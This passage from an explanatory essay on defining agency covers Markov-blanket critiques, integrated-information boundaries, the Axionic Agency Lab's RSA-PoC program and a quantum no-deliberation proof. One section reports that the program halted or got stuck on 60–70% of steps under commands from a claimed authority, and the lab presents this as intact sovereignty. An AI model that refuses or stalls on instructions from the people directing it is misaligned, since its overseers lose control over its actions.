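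The principle requires a mapping between the most likely internal state and the most likely external state for each state of the blanket, and this requirement was easy to meet. In the equal-coupling example, the best estimates of e and i given b are both b/2. In the one-way example, they are b/3 and 7b/12, so each still determines the other even though there is no blanket. As Aguilera and colleagues point out, such a mapping does not depend on a Markov blanket, so it is weak evidence that the internal state tracks anything.

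### The average flow and the moving estimate

They also found a gap in the derivation that remains even where the blanket is exact. The free energy principle links the gradient of free energy to an average flow, which is the external state's rate of change averaged over all the occasions when the blanket has a given value. The derivation then treats this average as the rate at which the most likely external state changes, which is a different quantity.

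The equal-coupling example shows the difference. Suppose b is 2, so the best estimate of e is 1. The variable e falls at a rate equal to its own value and rises at a rate of b/2, so its average flow is −1 + 1 = 0. But b changes at an average rate of −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, and since the best estimate of e is always half of b, that estimate falls at an average rate of 0.5. A variable that followed the average flow would stay at 1 while the best estimate fell.

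Aguilera and colleagues simulated larger cases with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable. A variable driven by the average flow drifted randomly, while the estimate it was supposed to match did not. The two also diverged when the noise was a hundred times smaller. To a first approximation, they agree only if there is no noise and the blanket has no effect on the environment, as with an observer that never acts.

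Friston and his colleagues sometimes made the weaker claim that a system looks only on average as if it performs inference. Aguilera and colleagues reply that the average can be misleading. In one two-variable system, every trajectory tends to spiral inward to a resting point, but the average flow for a fixed blanket state points outward. They compare the weaker claim to saying that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

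### Replies from proponents

Some restrictions on the principle predate this critique. Martin Biehl, whose definition of an entity applies to patterns in cellular automata, and two colleagues had published counterexamples to the principle. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle covers only blankets that emerge from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others, and only systems whose circulating flow does not connect the active and internal states with the sensory and external ones. They acknowledged that early formulations had not made the restriction to sparse flows explicit. The one-way chain falls outside the restricted principle because its circulating flow links e and i with a strength of 1/4. The restriction deals with the counterexamples, but it means that a physical boundary is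 not enough for the principle to apply.

Several proponents then published comments on the 2022 critique. Sakthivadivel, in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), accepted two of the critique's central derivations as largely correct for the principle as usually written, in terms of probabilities of states. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, granted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially their gradients. To re-examine the disputed claim that internal states descend a free energy gradient, Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, studied how circulating flows rotate the states around which a linear system settles.

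Friston objected that linear models describe living systems poorly, so Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. One was a pair of Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for their chaotic behaviour, coupled through one variable in each. Friston and colleagues had found a blanket there after approximating the distribution with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without that approximation and found that the variables on either side of the blanket still carried information about each other once the blanket was fixed. They also acknowledged that Friston's group had claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

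The other system was a network of six binary units, small enough for an exact calculation. It had a perfect blanket when the couplings were equal, but not when they were random and unequal. Across 10,000 configurations, networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This supports the linear result, although six variables are very few.

The best defence of the principle depends on that number. Heins and Da Costa (2022) agreed in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and derived exactly when it does. In the linear case with the usual wiring, a certain product of two sets of numbers must be zero. One set describes the circulation between external and sensory states, and the other describes the statistical links between sensory and internal states. If interactions are local, most entries in both sets are zero, and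 in a large system the nonzero entries are unlikely to coincide. For example, if two lists each have three nonzero entries in random places, the chance that none coincide is about 29% for lists of ten and 99% for lists of a thousand.

This shows why large systems could have blankets more often than small ones, but the entries in a real system aren't placed at random. An external and an internal variable on either side of the same patch of membrane are likely to share a sensory neighbour, and a full blanket requires every pair to be independent, including these. Heins and Da Costa accept that the answer depends on assumptions about how real couplings are distributed, and they leave checking those assumptions in realistic models to future work.

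*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes more confidently that blankets are rare in small, low-dimensional systems but ubiquitous in suitably large ones. This would not support the case for a blanket in the three-variable chain, but it might support one in a bacterium, which is small but made of a great many interacting molecules. Nobody has yet shown that the bacterium's blanket is exact or estimated how far from exact it is.

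Another defence treats the principle as a different kind of claim. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. They say it is not falsifiable as mathematics, though it may be falsifiable as a description of some class of real phenomena. The principle describes "things", in a sense they define. If that definition includes a Markov blanket, a system without one is not a counterexample, because it doesn't contain a "thing". But then we have to find out which systems do contain things before we can apply the principle to them. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach and lists the blanket among the principle's assumptions.

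Aguilera and colleagues also narrowed their criticism in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023), their reply to the comments on it. They said they had addressed only one of several technical theories within the wider programme, the one that includes the step from average flows to approximate inference.

More recent versions use the variables' whole histories, or paths, instead of their values at one moment. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the general condition that internal and external states are independent given the blanket's entire path. This repairs the one-way example, because the past values of b determine everything about i except its private noise, which e does not influence. But the equal-coupling example loses the blanket it had under the older version. There b responds to both e and i, so its path carries information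 about their sum. If we know that path and then learn that e was high, we should lower our estimate of i. The path version works better when each blanket variable responds directly to only one side, as the sensory and active states do in the wiring that Aguilera and colleagues assumed. If each variable also has its own independent noise, and the inside and outside are independent at the start given the state of the blanket, this kind of blanket follows from the wiring, so finding one adds little to what the wiring already shows.

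### A boundary that moves

A different approach draws the boundary around the most integrated part of a system. *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, 2018) uses Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. The calculation measures how strongly a set of elements in its current state constrains its own past and future, and then how much of that constraint is lost when the set is cut in two in the way that loses the least. It relies on interventions, because correlations alone do not show which elements act on which. The set with the highest Φ marks the system's boundary at that moment.

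Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia's model has three units, a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E, each of which is either +1 or −1. E influences S, S influences M and M influences E, each with strength 1, and every unit also influences itself with strength 0.25. An extra connection from M to S, with strength J, lets the would-be agent affect its own input. They varied J and calculated Φ for the pair SM and for the whole system SME, the only two sets with a Φ above zero.

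When J is large, the sensor responds mostly to the motor, and SM has a higher Φ than the whole system. The boundary then separates SM from the environment, but SM barely responds to that environment. When J is small, the whole system has the higher Φ, so there is no separate agent. Near J = 1.1, which of the two has the higher Φ depends on the current state of the units, so the boundary moves back and forth as that state changes.

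They propose that this movement is what agency consists in. Barandiaran and colleagues first identify an individual and then ask whether it modulates its exchange with its surroundings. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia treat the two together, so that an agent modulates its exchange by extending its boundary to take in part of the environment and then withdrawing it. Their tentative measure is

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

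where ΔΦ is the Φ of SM minus the Φ of SME, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. If ΔΦ were always 0.1, A would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it were 0.1 half of the time and −0.1 the other half, A would be 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. In the model, A rises above zero only in a narrow range around J = 1.1.

They then placed the agent in a world of two squares, one of them lit. The light had a one-in-32 chance of switching squares at each step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best performers, evolved 100 agents over 5,000 generations to spend as much time as possible in the light. They repeated this for 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment and measured A in the 20 best agents at each strength.

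At most connection strengths, most of the best agents had an A of zero, but at a strength of about 1, most had a positive A. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia speculate that the task is possible but not trivial at that strength, because the signal is just strong enough to rise above the noise and the agent has to integrate what it senses. With stronger connections, the agents did better, and simple reactions were enough.

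This is suggestive, but A does not track success at a goal, since the agents that found the light most easily mostly scored zero. In the first model, A was positive near J = 1.1 even though the units had no goal. The measure combines individuality with a form of asymmetry but leaves out normativity, the third condition that Barandiaran and colleagues set. On their definition, a positive A could therefore count in favour of agency but could not establish it.

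The two boundary criteria also select different things. In the three-unit model, the sensor and the motor are the only parts of the agent. If we treat them as the blanket, the agent has no internal states to interpret under the free energy principle. Φ can still pick out the pair as one system, because it measures how strongly the parts depend on each other, which doesn't require internal states.

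### Boundaries without agents

The condition for a Markov blanket treats e and i alike, so it does not determine which side is the agent. In the equal-coupling example, we could swap the two variables without changing any number in A. If i can be described as inferring e, then e can equally be described as inferring i. The modeller decides which one to call "internal", so the boundary of the agent still depends on an observer, which a statistical definition was supposed to avoid.

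Things that are not agents can also have Markov blankets. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the concept to a cup, whose wall, rim and handle carry every causal influence between its interior and the outside. It treats the cup's blanket and its user's blanket as different kinds of boundary, but the independence condition alone cannot express that difference. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tests for blankets around spots that copy themselves in a simulated chemical reaction. It describes the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for reading a system as inferring its surroundings. It also notes that Beer's and Biehl's criteria for lifelike patterns do not test for this kind of independence, so a glider could count as an individual on their accounts whether or not it has a blanket.

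The case for treating a bacterium as an individual rests on the metabolism that builds its membrane, and small correlations across that membrane would not undo that case either. Failing a blanket test would therefore show that a system is not an agent only if someone had first shown that every agent needs a blanket, and what kind it needs. The results on linear systems, Lorenz equations and binary networks do not address that question.

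Friston himself has since co-written a definition of minimal agency that does not list a blanket among its criteria. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, follow Davidson and require an agent's actions to be intentional (stemming from its own beliefs and desires), rational (following sensibly from its world-model) and explainable (open to an observer's causal explanation in those terms). In their model, beliefs are probabilities that the system assigns to hidden states of the world, and desires are preferences about what it will observe. The system is in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or look for a cue, and the possible outcomes include cheese and a shock. By changing the structure of the system's world-model, they produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, and they use empowerment to distinguish them. The three-variable chain has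 nothing that corresponds to a preference or to a choice between actions, so it would not qualify under this definition even with a perfect blanket.

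## A program that may act only on its stated reasons

On the standard theory of action, a person acts for a reason only if the reason helps to cause the action. Software often produces reasons that fail this condition. A chatbot can produce an answer and then write an explanation that had no influence on it. In January 2026, David McFadzean of the Axionic Agency Lab reported on the Reflective Sovereign Agent proof of concept (RSA-PoC), a program designed to prevent this. The program cannot act until it has written a justification, and the justification limits what it can do next.

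The lab's founding announcement, *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025), proposes studying when a system counts as an agent. It treats a system as an agent only while the system meets certain conditions.

The lab publishes its own papers, and McFadzean credits the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. The details below come from study notes on the papers and blog posts, so the originals may differ in places. An AI system wrote the notes, as it explains in *Axionic Agency Research*. Its index to them, *Axionic Papers* (2026), calls them working notes and names the lab as the authoritative source.

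### One step of the program

In the first version, which McFadzean (2026), in *VIII.2 — Minimal Viable Reflective Agent*, calls v0.1, the program chooses among ten actions in a small artificial environment. Some actions are temptations, which earn a high reward but violate the program's preferences. Others are safe but earn less. The program has fixed lists of beliefs and preferences, each with its own identifier. Every step has five stages:

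1. A generator writes a justification, which is a structured record that cites beliefs and preferences by their identifiers.
2. A compiler checks the form of the record and translates it into a constraint on action. It doesn't interpret the record or repair mistakes, and the same record with the same available actions always gives the same constraint.
3. The program removes the actions that the constraint forbids.
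4. A selector picks one of the remaining actions. It can see the state of the environment and which actions remain, but not the justification, the beliefs or the preferences.
5. The program carries out the action.

Suppose the program has a preference for keeping a log, and deleting the log would earn the most reward. A justification that cites this preference could compile into a constraint that forbids deletion. The selector would then choose from the other nine actions with no information about why deletion was missing. If the selector could read the justification, its wording might influence the choice directly, and experimenters couldn't tell whether the constraint had affected the choice.

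McFadzean's (2026) plan for the whole project, *VIII.1 — Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency*, also requires a justification to contain a derivation, a chain of steps in a formal language that a computer can always check. If the justification fails to compile, the program halts. If its constraints never forbid anything the program could otherwise have done, the run counts as a failure.

McFadzean compares the program with a "null agent" that has no reasons. The null agent may have memory and tools and may respond to the results of its past actions. It may not have lasting preferences other than reward, constraints that it endorses for itself, or justifications that control which actions are available. In the first experiment, the results were as follows:

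| Condition | Steps | Steps that violated a preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 50 | 100% | 500 |
| Full program | 50 | 76% | 414 |
| Scrambled justifications | Halted at step 1 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Compiler bypassed | 50 | 100% | 500 |

McFadzean calls the difference of 86 points the "agency tax", meaning the points lost by refusing rewarding actions that violate the program's preferences. The justifications changed what the full program did, but it still violated a preference on 38 of its 50 steps. Its constraints forbade at least one available action on 25 steps, and only 12 steps had no violation, so the program violated a preference on at least 13 of the steps where its constraints ruled something out.

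### Reasons that forbid and reasons that favour

The design gives an unusually exact answer to the problem of Davidson's climber, which is how a reason must cause an action for the action to be intentional. In RSA-PoC, a reason can affect an action only by compiling into a constraint.

However, the justifications only forbid actions, so they may explain only what the program avoids. A man who turns on the light because he wants to see has a reason for that particular action. If RSA-PoC's justification leaves four actions available, it need not explain why the selector takes one rather than another. When McFadzean bypassed the compiler, the selector violated a preference at every step and earned as much as the null agent, which suggests that reward was guiding its choices.

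According to *Axionic Agency — Interlude V*, a false justification can also bind the program, because the compiler checks structure and not meaning. This is a smaller problem, since people also act for reasons based on false beliefs, as when someone presses a light switch without knowing it is broken.

### Four ablations

McFadzean tests whether a component is constitutive of agency (part of what makes the system an agent) by removing it. The component was constitutive if the program's agency collapses, but not if the program merely performs worse. *From Power to Agency* (2026), a post from just before the experiments, applies the same rule to the program as a whole, so that if removing a component causes no collapse, the agency was never real.

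In January 2026, McFadzean reported four such ablations in *VIII.6 — Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency*, having registered the plan in advance. By then, the generator worked from a prompt, the text given to a language model. The program also had a "normative state", a store of commitments and past decisions that could guide later decisions.

| Component | What McFadzean removed | What he kept |
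|---|---|---|
| Justification traces | The derivations behind the constraints | The constraints' identifiers and the compiling interface |
| Meaning during deliberation | The recognisable names of objects in the prompt, which he replaced with code names | The structure of the problem |
| Reflection | The ability to write to the normative state | The ability to read from it |
| Persistence | The contents of the normative state at the end of each episode | The ability to write to it within an episode |

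Each ablation caused collapse on all five seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), though five runs are few. McFadzean also kept the section of the prompt that held past decisions at a constant 512 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). Otherwise the prompt would have grown as the program made more decisions, and its length alone could have carried information from one step to the next.

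The verdict in all four cases was "ontological collapse", which McFadzean defines as the loss of authored constraint-following, meaning that the program no longer follows constraints it has produced for itself. He distinguishes this from a broken link between justification and action, from capture by unauthorised incentives, and from behaviour equivalent to a fixed policy or a simulator. He excluded crashes as technical failures rather than counting them as collapse.

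The reflection test blocks the program's writes to its normative state, but McFadzean found that the v3.0 program had never made any, so the test would have changed nothing. He connected the channel for these writes in v3.1 and then showed that removing it caused collapse. But the v3.0 program had been working without the channel, and he had used that version for the first two ablations. Either an agent with this architecture does not need to record its decisions, or the v3.0 program was not an agent and the first two ablations could not have removed its agency.

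McFadzean could reply that the later test put the program under "novelty pressure", which a program could not handle without new precedents. That is plausible, but it would show only that the program needs to record its decisions in order to cope with novelty.

### Readable and opaque rules

The project's last experiment tested whether the program could discover contradictions among its rules by encountering them. *VIII.7 — Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)* (McFadzean, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid in which the program can move in four directions, collect, deposit or stamp. Some tasks have no special constraints, some require a stamp, and others constrain two deliveries. The rules contain deliberate contradictions, and the program has a procedure for repairing them.

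McFadzean now measured collapse by task performance, counting a program as collapsed if it succeeded at most 10% of the time or halted immediately. The intact program always succeeded. Across the project's versions, the success rate fell to 0% without justification traces, to 5–10% without reflection, and to about 10% without persistence. The last figure is at the threshold, so a slightly more successful program would not have counted as collapsed.

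For the final ablation, in v4.4, McFadzean replaced the text of each rule's conditions and effects with meaningless labels. He kept each rule's identifier, type and priority, and the "collision traces" that record which rule blocked the program and when.

| | Readable rules | Opaque rules |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100/100 | 0/100 |
| Times the program detected a contradiction | 90 | 0 |
| Repairs | 10 | 0 |
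| Failures at the execution check | 0 | 0 |

The difference is as large as possible, but the 100 results in each column may not be independent. The program's normative state carries over between episodes, so ten repairs could have produced many later successes.

With opaque rules, the program could still act and received the collision traces, but it never detected a contradiction and so never began a repair. McFadzean concludes that collisions cannot reveal contradictions, because they show which rule applied and when, but not why. Suppose one rule forbids depositing an unstamped parcel and another forbids stamping parcels. A program that can read both rules can work out that no parcel may ever be deposited. If it knows only that rule 7 blocked it at step 12 and rule 9 at step 13, it has much less information to reason from.

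The program may still be able to discover the conflict if it also records what it was trying to do each time. It could notice that rule 7 blocks every deposit of an unstamped parcel and rule 9 blocks every attempt to stamp one. After enough attempts, it could infer that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a delivery. This would require a method for learning rules from experience, but the notes describe only a procedure for repairing contradictions the program has already detected. If the program detects contradictions by comparing the conditions and effects of its rules, replacing them with labels guarantees that it will find none. The result would then show a limit of this repair procedure, and a program that could learn from blocked attempts might do better.

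The earlier ablation with code names may instead show a limit of the language model. McFadzean replaced each name with exactly one code name and translated the output back. This substitution preserves every logical relation in the problem. A theorem prover, which derives conclusions from the form of statements alone, would have produced the same derivation with either set of names. If the generator failed with code names, it was probably relying on what the model had learned about the original words. Another model, or a generator that reasoned only from form, might have kept working without access to what the names meant.

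In *VIII.5 — Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure* (McFadzean, 2026), McFadzean found that commands from a claimed authority did not make the program obey, but they did not sway the control system either. He therefore limited the result to the language model and prompts he had used. The ablation with code names needs the same qualification until someone repeats it with other generators.

### Collapse by design

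McFadzean could have predicted some of the collapses from the design alone. The program halts whenever a justification fails to compile. In v0.1 he scrambled the justifications in a way that broke the compiler's rules, so the program had to stop at the first step. When he bypassed the compiler, nothing limited the selector's choices, and it behaved like the null agent.

A microwave oven will not run without its door switch, because its designers made the power depend on the switch. By McFadzean's rule, the switch would be constitutive of heating food, although an oven could heat food without one. Similarly, someone could build a program that writes a justification before each action but carries on without one if the compiler fails. RSA-PoC's halting does not show that such a program would lack agency.

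The first experiment is still a useful check on the software. With the compiler bypassed, the program earned the same reward as the null agent and violated its preferences just as often. The two might have behaved differently if the justifications had been influencing the selector through some hidden route, so this is some evidence that the justifications affected the program's actions only through the constraints.

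The ablations in v3.0 and v3.1 are harder to dismiss as forced halting, because the program had to attempt to run and McFadzean excluded crashes. But the definition of collapse causes a similar difficulty. If a constraint is "authored" only when the program has derived it from its own reasons, a program without derivations cannot follow authored constraints, however it behaves. The definition of a minimal viable reflective sovereign agent also requires all four components, so a program that lacks one fails to qualify before it runs.

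In the v4 experiments, task success is a measure defined independently of the components. Yet McFadzean says task performance does not define this kind of agency, and *Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency* (2026), a post about the results, calls agency a matter of constraint rather than skill. With opaque rules, the program failed its task, but its rules could still stop it from acting, the feature the project treats as most important. McFadzean can answer that a sovereign agent must also be able to revise its rules. The 0/100 result shows that the program did not revise them, but not that its reasons had stopped governing its actions.

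The project has also treated halting inconsistently. When faced with commands from a claimed authority, the v2.1 program halted or got stuck about 60–70% of the time. McFadzean counted this as a loss of availability and concluded that the program's sovereignty was intact, since pressure had blocked its actions without redirecting them. In v4, an immediate halt counts as the collapse of agency. The causes differ, since outside pressure blocked the first program while the second lacked a component. But if the cause decides how a halt is classified, observers cannot tell from the halt alone whether agency has been lost. They would also have to know what the experimenter did and already believe that the missing component was essential.

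McFadzean threw out some of his runs during the v2 experiments. In one set, the program had a real choice at too few steps, and some of the recorded actions were substitutes it had not chosen. He fixed these problems before running the test again.

A stronger ablation would use a standard of agency that does not mention the component being removed. For instance, an experimenter could apply the test from Kenton and colleagues by changing what the program's actions do. If the program adapted equally well with and without its justification traces, the traces would not be necessary for agency in that sense. If it adapted only with them, we would learn something that does not already follow from the program's definition.

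### The limits McFadzean sets

McFadzean limits the final result to one class of architecture. He does not claim that the four components are sufficient for general agency, that they are necessary in every system, or that living things work this way. He also does not claim that the program can handle vague rules or that it solves the problem of aligning AI with human values.

The post on the results narrows the claim further, to "episodic repair-driven agents without gradient access to rule semantics". Such agents work in separate episodes, change their rules only to repair conflicts, and cannot learn what the rules mean by gradually adjusting their parameters, as neural networks do in training. The post leaves open whether another system, given unlimited training, could infer its rules from feedback. Even the narrower claim is broader than the evidence, because McFadzean tested only versions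 of one program.

The project makes much larger claims elsewhere. *The Load-Bearing Parts of Agency* (2026) presents the four components as conditions for agency in general, and infers that many apparent failures of alignment happen because a system lacks the agency needed to hold values. *Axionic Agency FAQ*, an overview on the site that hosts the study notes, calls the four components "mathematically necessary", which no set of ablations on one program could establish.

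For the existence claim, the experiments take C to be the versions of RSA-PoC that lack one component. They may support the conclusion that nothing in that narrow class meets the project's conditions, but a bacterium is not in the class. It writes no justifications, yet Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent because it regulates itself to stay alive. Few people would disagree if McFadzean denied only that a bacterium is a *reflective sovereign* agent. To deny that it is an agent at all, he would need an argument that agency requires explicit reasons, because the design of the ablations already assumes this.

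### What failure would have meant

A month before the experiments, *Axionic Alignment Roadmap* (2025) stated how the lab would interpret failure. If nobody could build a system that met its conditions, this would indicate that agency of the Axionic kind is unrealisable in practice. It would not be grounds for redefining the conditions afterwards. Together with the rules in the later papers and posts, this gives four possible outcomes:

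| Outcome | The project's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Removing a component causes collapse | The component is constitutive of agency |
| Removing it only makes the program worse | The component is not constitutive, and the claimed agency was not real |
| A language model often halts under the constraints | The model is far from agency, and the architecture is unaffected |
| Attempts to build such a system fail | This kind of agency cannot be achieved in practice |

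The lab deserves credit for committing itself in advance, because a project can otherwise weaken its definition until some program passes. None of the four outcomes, however, would count against the idea that agency requires binding reasons. A definition of agency does not have to be refutable by experiment, but if no result could count against this one, a successful result cannot count in its favour either.

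Treating frequent halts as evidence that a model lacks agency is also too hasty. McFadzean lists four kinds of halt: the justification has the wrong format, its derivation is invalid, the program cannot find a derivation, or its constraints leave no action available. A language model that puts an identifier in the wrong place would cause the first kind, and so would a person who had excellent reasons but had never learned the format. Before drawing a conclusion about agency, an experimenter should count each kind separately and check whether practice with the format removes the halts.

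Failed attempts to build a system would also be weak evidence that nobody could build one. Another passage in the roadmap gives a more cautious interpretation, that failure at any step only narrows the range of architectures that might work. McFadzean did not have to choose between the two interpretations, because he concluded that he had succeeded. He presents the final program as proof that a minimal reflective sovereign agent, as the lab defines it, exists.

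## A proof that a purely quantum system cannot deliberate

McFadzean drew conclusions about a class of programs from tests on versions of one program. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, try to prove that no purely quantum system can be an agent. They use "agency" to mean deliberation, or choosing among actions using a world-model.

### The constraint and the conditions

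A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines states that we ordinarily think of as alternatives, such as an electron's spin pointing up and pointing down. If nothing disturbs the system, it evolves unitarily. Unitary evolution is reversible and linear. Linearity means that we can find out what happens to a superposition by working out what happens to each part and adding the results.

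Systems that interact with their surroundings usually undergo decoherence, in which information about the system spreads into the surroundings and the system then behaves as if it were in one of a fixed set of distinct states. A basis is a complete set of perfectly distinguishable states, and decoherence singles out one basis, called the preferred basis. For everyday objects, this basis consists roughly of definite positions.

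Adlam and colleagues define a purely quantum system as one that evolves unitarily, without decoherence and without collapse (the sudden change to a single outcome that textbooks associate with measurement). They take such a system to have no preferred basis, and for most of the argument they assume its environment has none either. This is the constraint C in their version of the existence claim. The constraint does not cover people, even if the Everett interpretation is right and the whole universe evolves unitarily, because decoherence still gives people and their surroundings a preferred basis.

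For A, they propose three necessary conditions. An agent must be able to build a world-model, use it to predict the probable results of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when there is a 0.8 chance of rain. She values exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. The expected utility of walking is therefore 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

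To make this comparison, she has to imagine walking in one copy of her world-model and taking the bus in another. Adlam and colleagues call this copying perhaps their most important assumption. In the proof, they leave out probabilities and let the agent know exactly what each action would do to a given state. This makes the task easier for a quantum agent, because modelling both rain and sunshine would take even more copies.

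### The no-cloning theorem

The simplest quantum system is a qubit. Its state can be written

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis and a and b are numbers called amplitudes. A measurement in this basis gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Fidelity measures how close one state is to another, from 0 to 1. When the target is |0⟩, the fidelity is just the probability that a measurement would give 0.

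Suppose that a machine can copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit |R⟩:

|0⟩|R⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩|R⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Because the machine is linear, this already determines what it does to a superposition:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|R⟩ → a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two real copies of the superposition would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two expressions match only if a or b is zero, in which case the state is not a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Therefore, no machine can perfectly copy every unknown state. The important exception is that a machine can make perfect copies if its designer knows a basis that includes the state.

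The theorem creates a problem for an agent building a world-model in a purely quantum environment, because the agent cannot copy the unknown states around it. It could instead swap a state into its own memory, but that would remove the state from the environment. A model of that state would then be useless for deciding how to act there, unless the environment contained other systems in the same or a similar state.

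Evaluating actions also requires copying, because the agent needs a separate copy of its model for each action. With only one copy, the agent must undo the first action before trying the second, and undoing it also erases the result. If the agent records the result before undoing the action, the record and the model generally become entangled, meaning that neither has a complete state of its own, and the agent cannot recover the original model while it keeps the record.

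Adlam and colleagues also consider applying both actions to one copy in superposition. With equal weights, this gives (U₁|ψ⟩ + U₂|ψ⟩)/√2, where U₁ and U₂ are the two actions. Swapping the two results leaves this expression unchanged, so the agent cannot tell which action produced which result. Unequal weights would help only if the agent knew which basis to use, because the weights depend on the basis.

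### Choosing with a supply of copies

An agent could avoid the copying problem if its environment contained many systems in the same state. Adlam and colleagues think this is unrealistic, but they assume it to see whether the agent could then deliberate. Under that assumption, the agent can build a model and test actions, so reliable choice is the only condition left to check.

Let the agent's goal be to put a qubit into the state |0⟩. It takes two copies of |ψ⟩ and tries one action on each:

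U₁|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

U₂|ψ⟩ = c|0⟩ + d|1⟩

From here on, the four amplitudes describe the results of the tests. The better action is U₁ if |a| is at least as large as |c|, and U₂ otherwise. The agent then lets the two tested qubits control what it does to a third copy. If one action has clearly worked and the other has clearly failed, the choice is obvious:

|01⟩|ψ⟩ → |01⟩ U₁|ψ⟩

|10⟩|ψ⟩ → |10⟩ U₂|ψ⟩

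Usually, however, the tested qubits are in a superposition of all four possible results. By linearity, the whole system ends up in the state

ac|?⟩ + ad|01⟩ U₁|ψ⟩ + bc|10⟩ U₂|ψ⟩ + bd|?′⟩

where |?⟩ and |?′⟩ stand for whatever the designer wants to happen when both actions seem to have worked or both seem to have failed. If U₁ is better, the third copy should end up in the state U₁|ψ⟩, but one of the terms contains U₂|ψ⟩. The designer can try to choose |?⟩ and |?′⟩ so that they combine with this term and leave only U₁|ψ⟩. Adlam and colleagues show that this works only for special values of the amplitudes. In general, the third copy undergoes a mixture of the two actions and becomes entangled with the tested qubits.

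The proof assumes that the agent has a limited set of actions, none of which always works. A machine that could reset any qubit to |0⟩ would achieve the goal every time without testing anything. Adlam and colleagues say that such a machine would not be an agent, because it would never need to deliberate.

### A circuit that does worse than doing nothing

They illustrate the problem with an agent that has two actions, "do nothing" and "flip", which turns |0⟩ into |1⟩ and |1⟩ into |0⟩. The environment's state is

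|ψ⟩ = √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩

Doing nothing leaves the qubit's fidelity to the target at 3/4, while flipping the qubit reduces it to 1/4. The agent starts without this information, so it tests both actions. If neither does better in the tests, it applies an equal superposition of the two.

| Tested qubits | Probability | What happens to the third copy | Fidelity with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
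| 00: both seem to work | 3/16 | Superposition of both actions | 1/2 |
| 01: doing nothing seems to work | 9/16 | Nothing | 3/4 |
| 10: flipping seems to work | 1/16 | Flip | 1/4 |
| 11: neither seems to work | 3/16 | Superposition of both actions | 1/2 |

The average fidelity, weighted by probability, is 40/64, or 0.625. An agent that always did nothing would reach 0.75, so testing the actions makes the outcome worse in this case.

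The comparison is a little unfair, because a system that always does nothing would fail completely if the state were |1⟩. If p is the fidelity that doing nothing would give, the circuit's fidelity is p² + (1 − p)², while an agent that always knew the better action would reach the larger of p and 1 − p. The circuit matches this ideal agent only when p is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Adlam and colleagues tested this circuit and three others on 26 states spread evenly over the possible qubit states. The two-action circuit reached an average fidelity of 2/3. They describe averages of this size as only slightly better than taking a random state from the environment, which gives 1/2. However, even a perfect choice between the circuit's two actions, doing nothing and flipping, would average only about 0.74 on the same states, so the circuit achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over 1/2.

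### More copies and better choices

Adlam and colleagues allow the agent unlimited copies, but their proof uses only two of them for testing. A short argument extends the result to any finite number. Unitary evolution cannot make two states easier to tell apart than they already were. Consider

√0.51|0⟩ + i√0.49|1⟩ and √0.49|0⟩ + i√0.51|1⟩

where i is the square root of −1. These states are almost identical, with an overlap of 0.9998 on a scale from 0 (perfectly distinguishable) to 1 (the same). The agent should leave the first alone and flip the second, but the resulting states would have an overlap of only 0.02. No unitary operation on three copies can separate them that much. Extra copies help with this pair, but for any finite number of copies there are pairs of states too similar for the agent to treat correctly.

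So no purely quantum agent can choose perfectly in every case. But in the difficult cases the two actions are almost equally good, so a wrong choice lowers the fidelity very little. When one action is clearly better, an agent with enough copies can do well. Suppose it tries each action on 20 copies, counts how many in each group are in the state |0⟩, and uses the comparison to control what it does to a fresh copy. Every step can be unitary, with the counts held in superposition. For the state in the example, the parts of the superposition in which flipping does at least as well as doing nothing have a total probability below (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. The fidelity would therefore be above 0.748, compared with 0.625 for the original circuit and 0.75 for a perfect choice.

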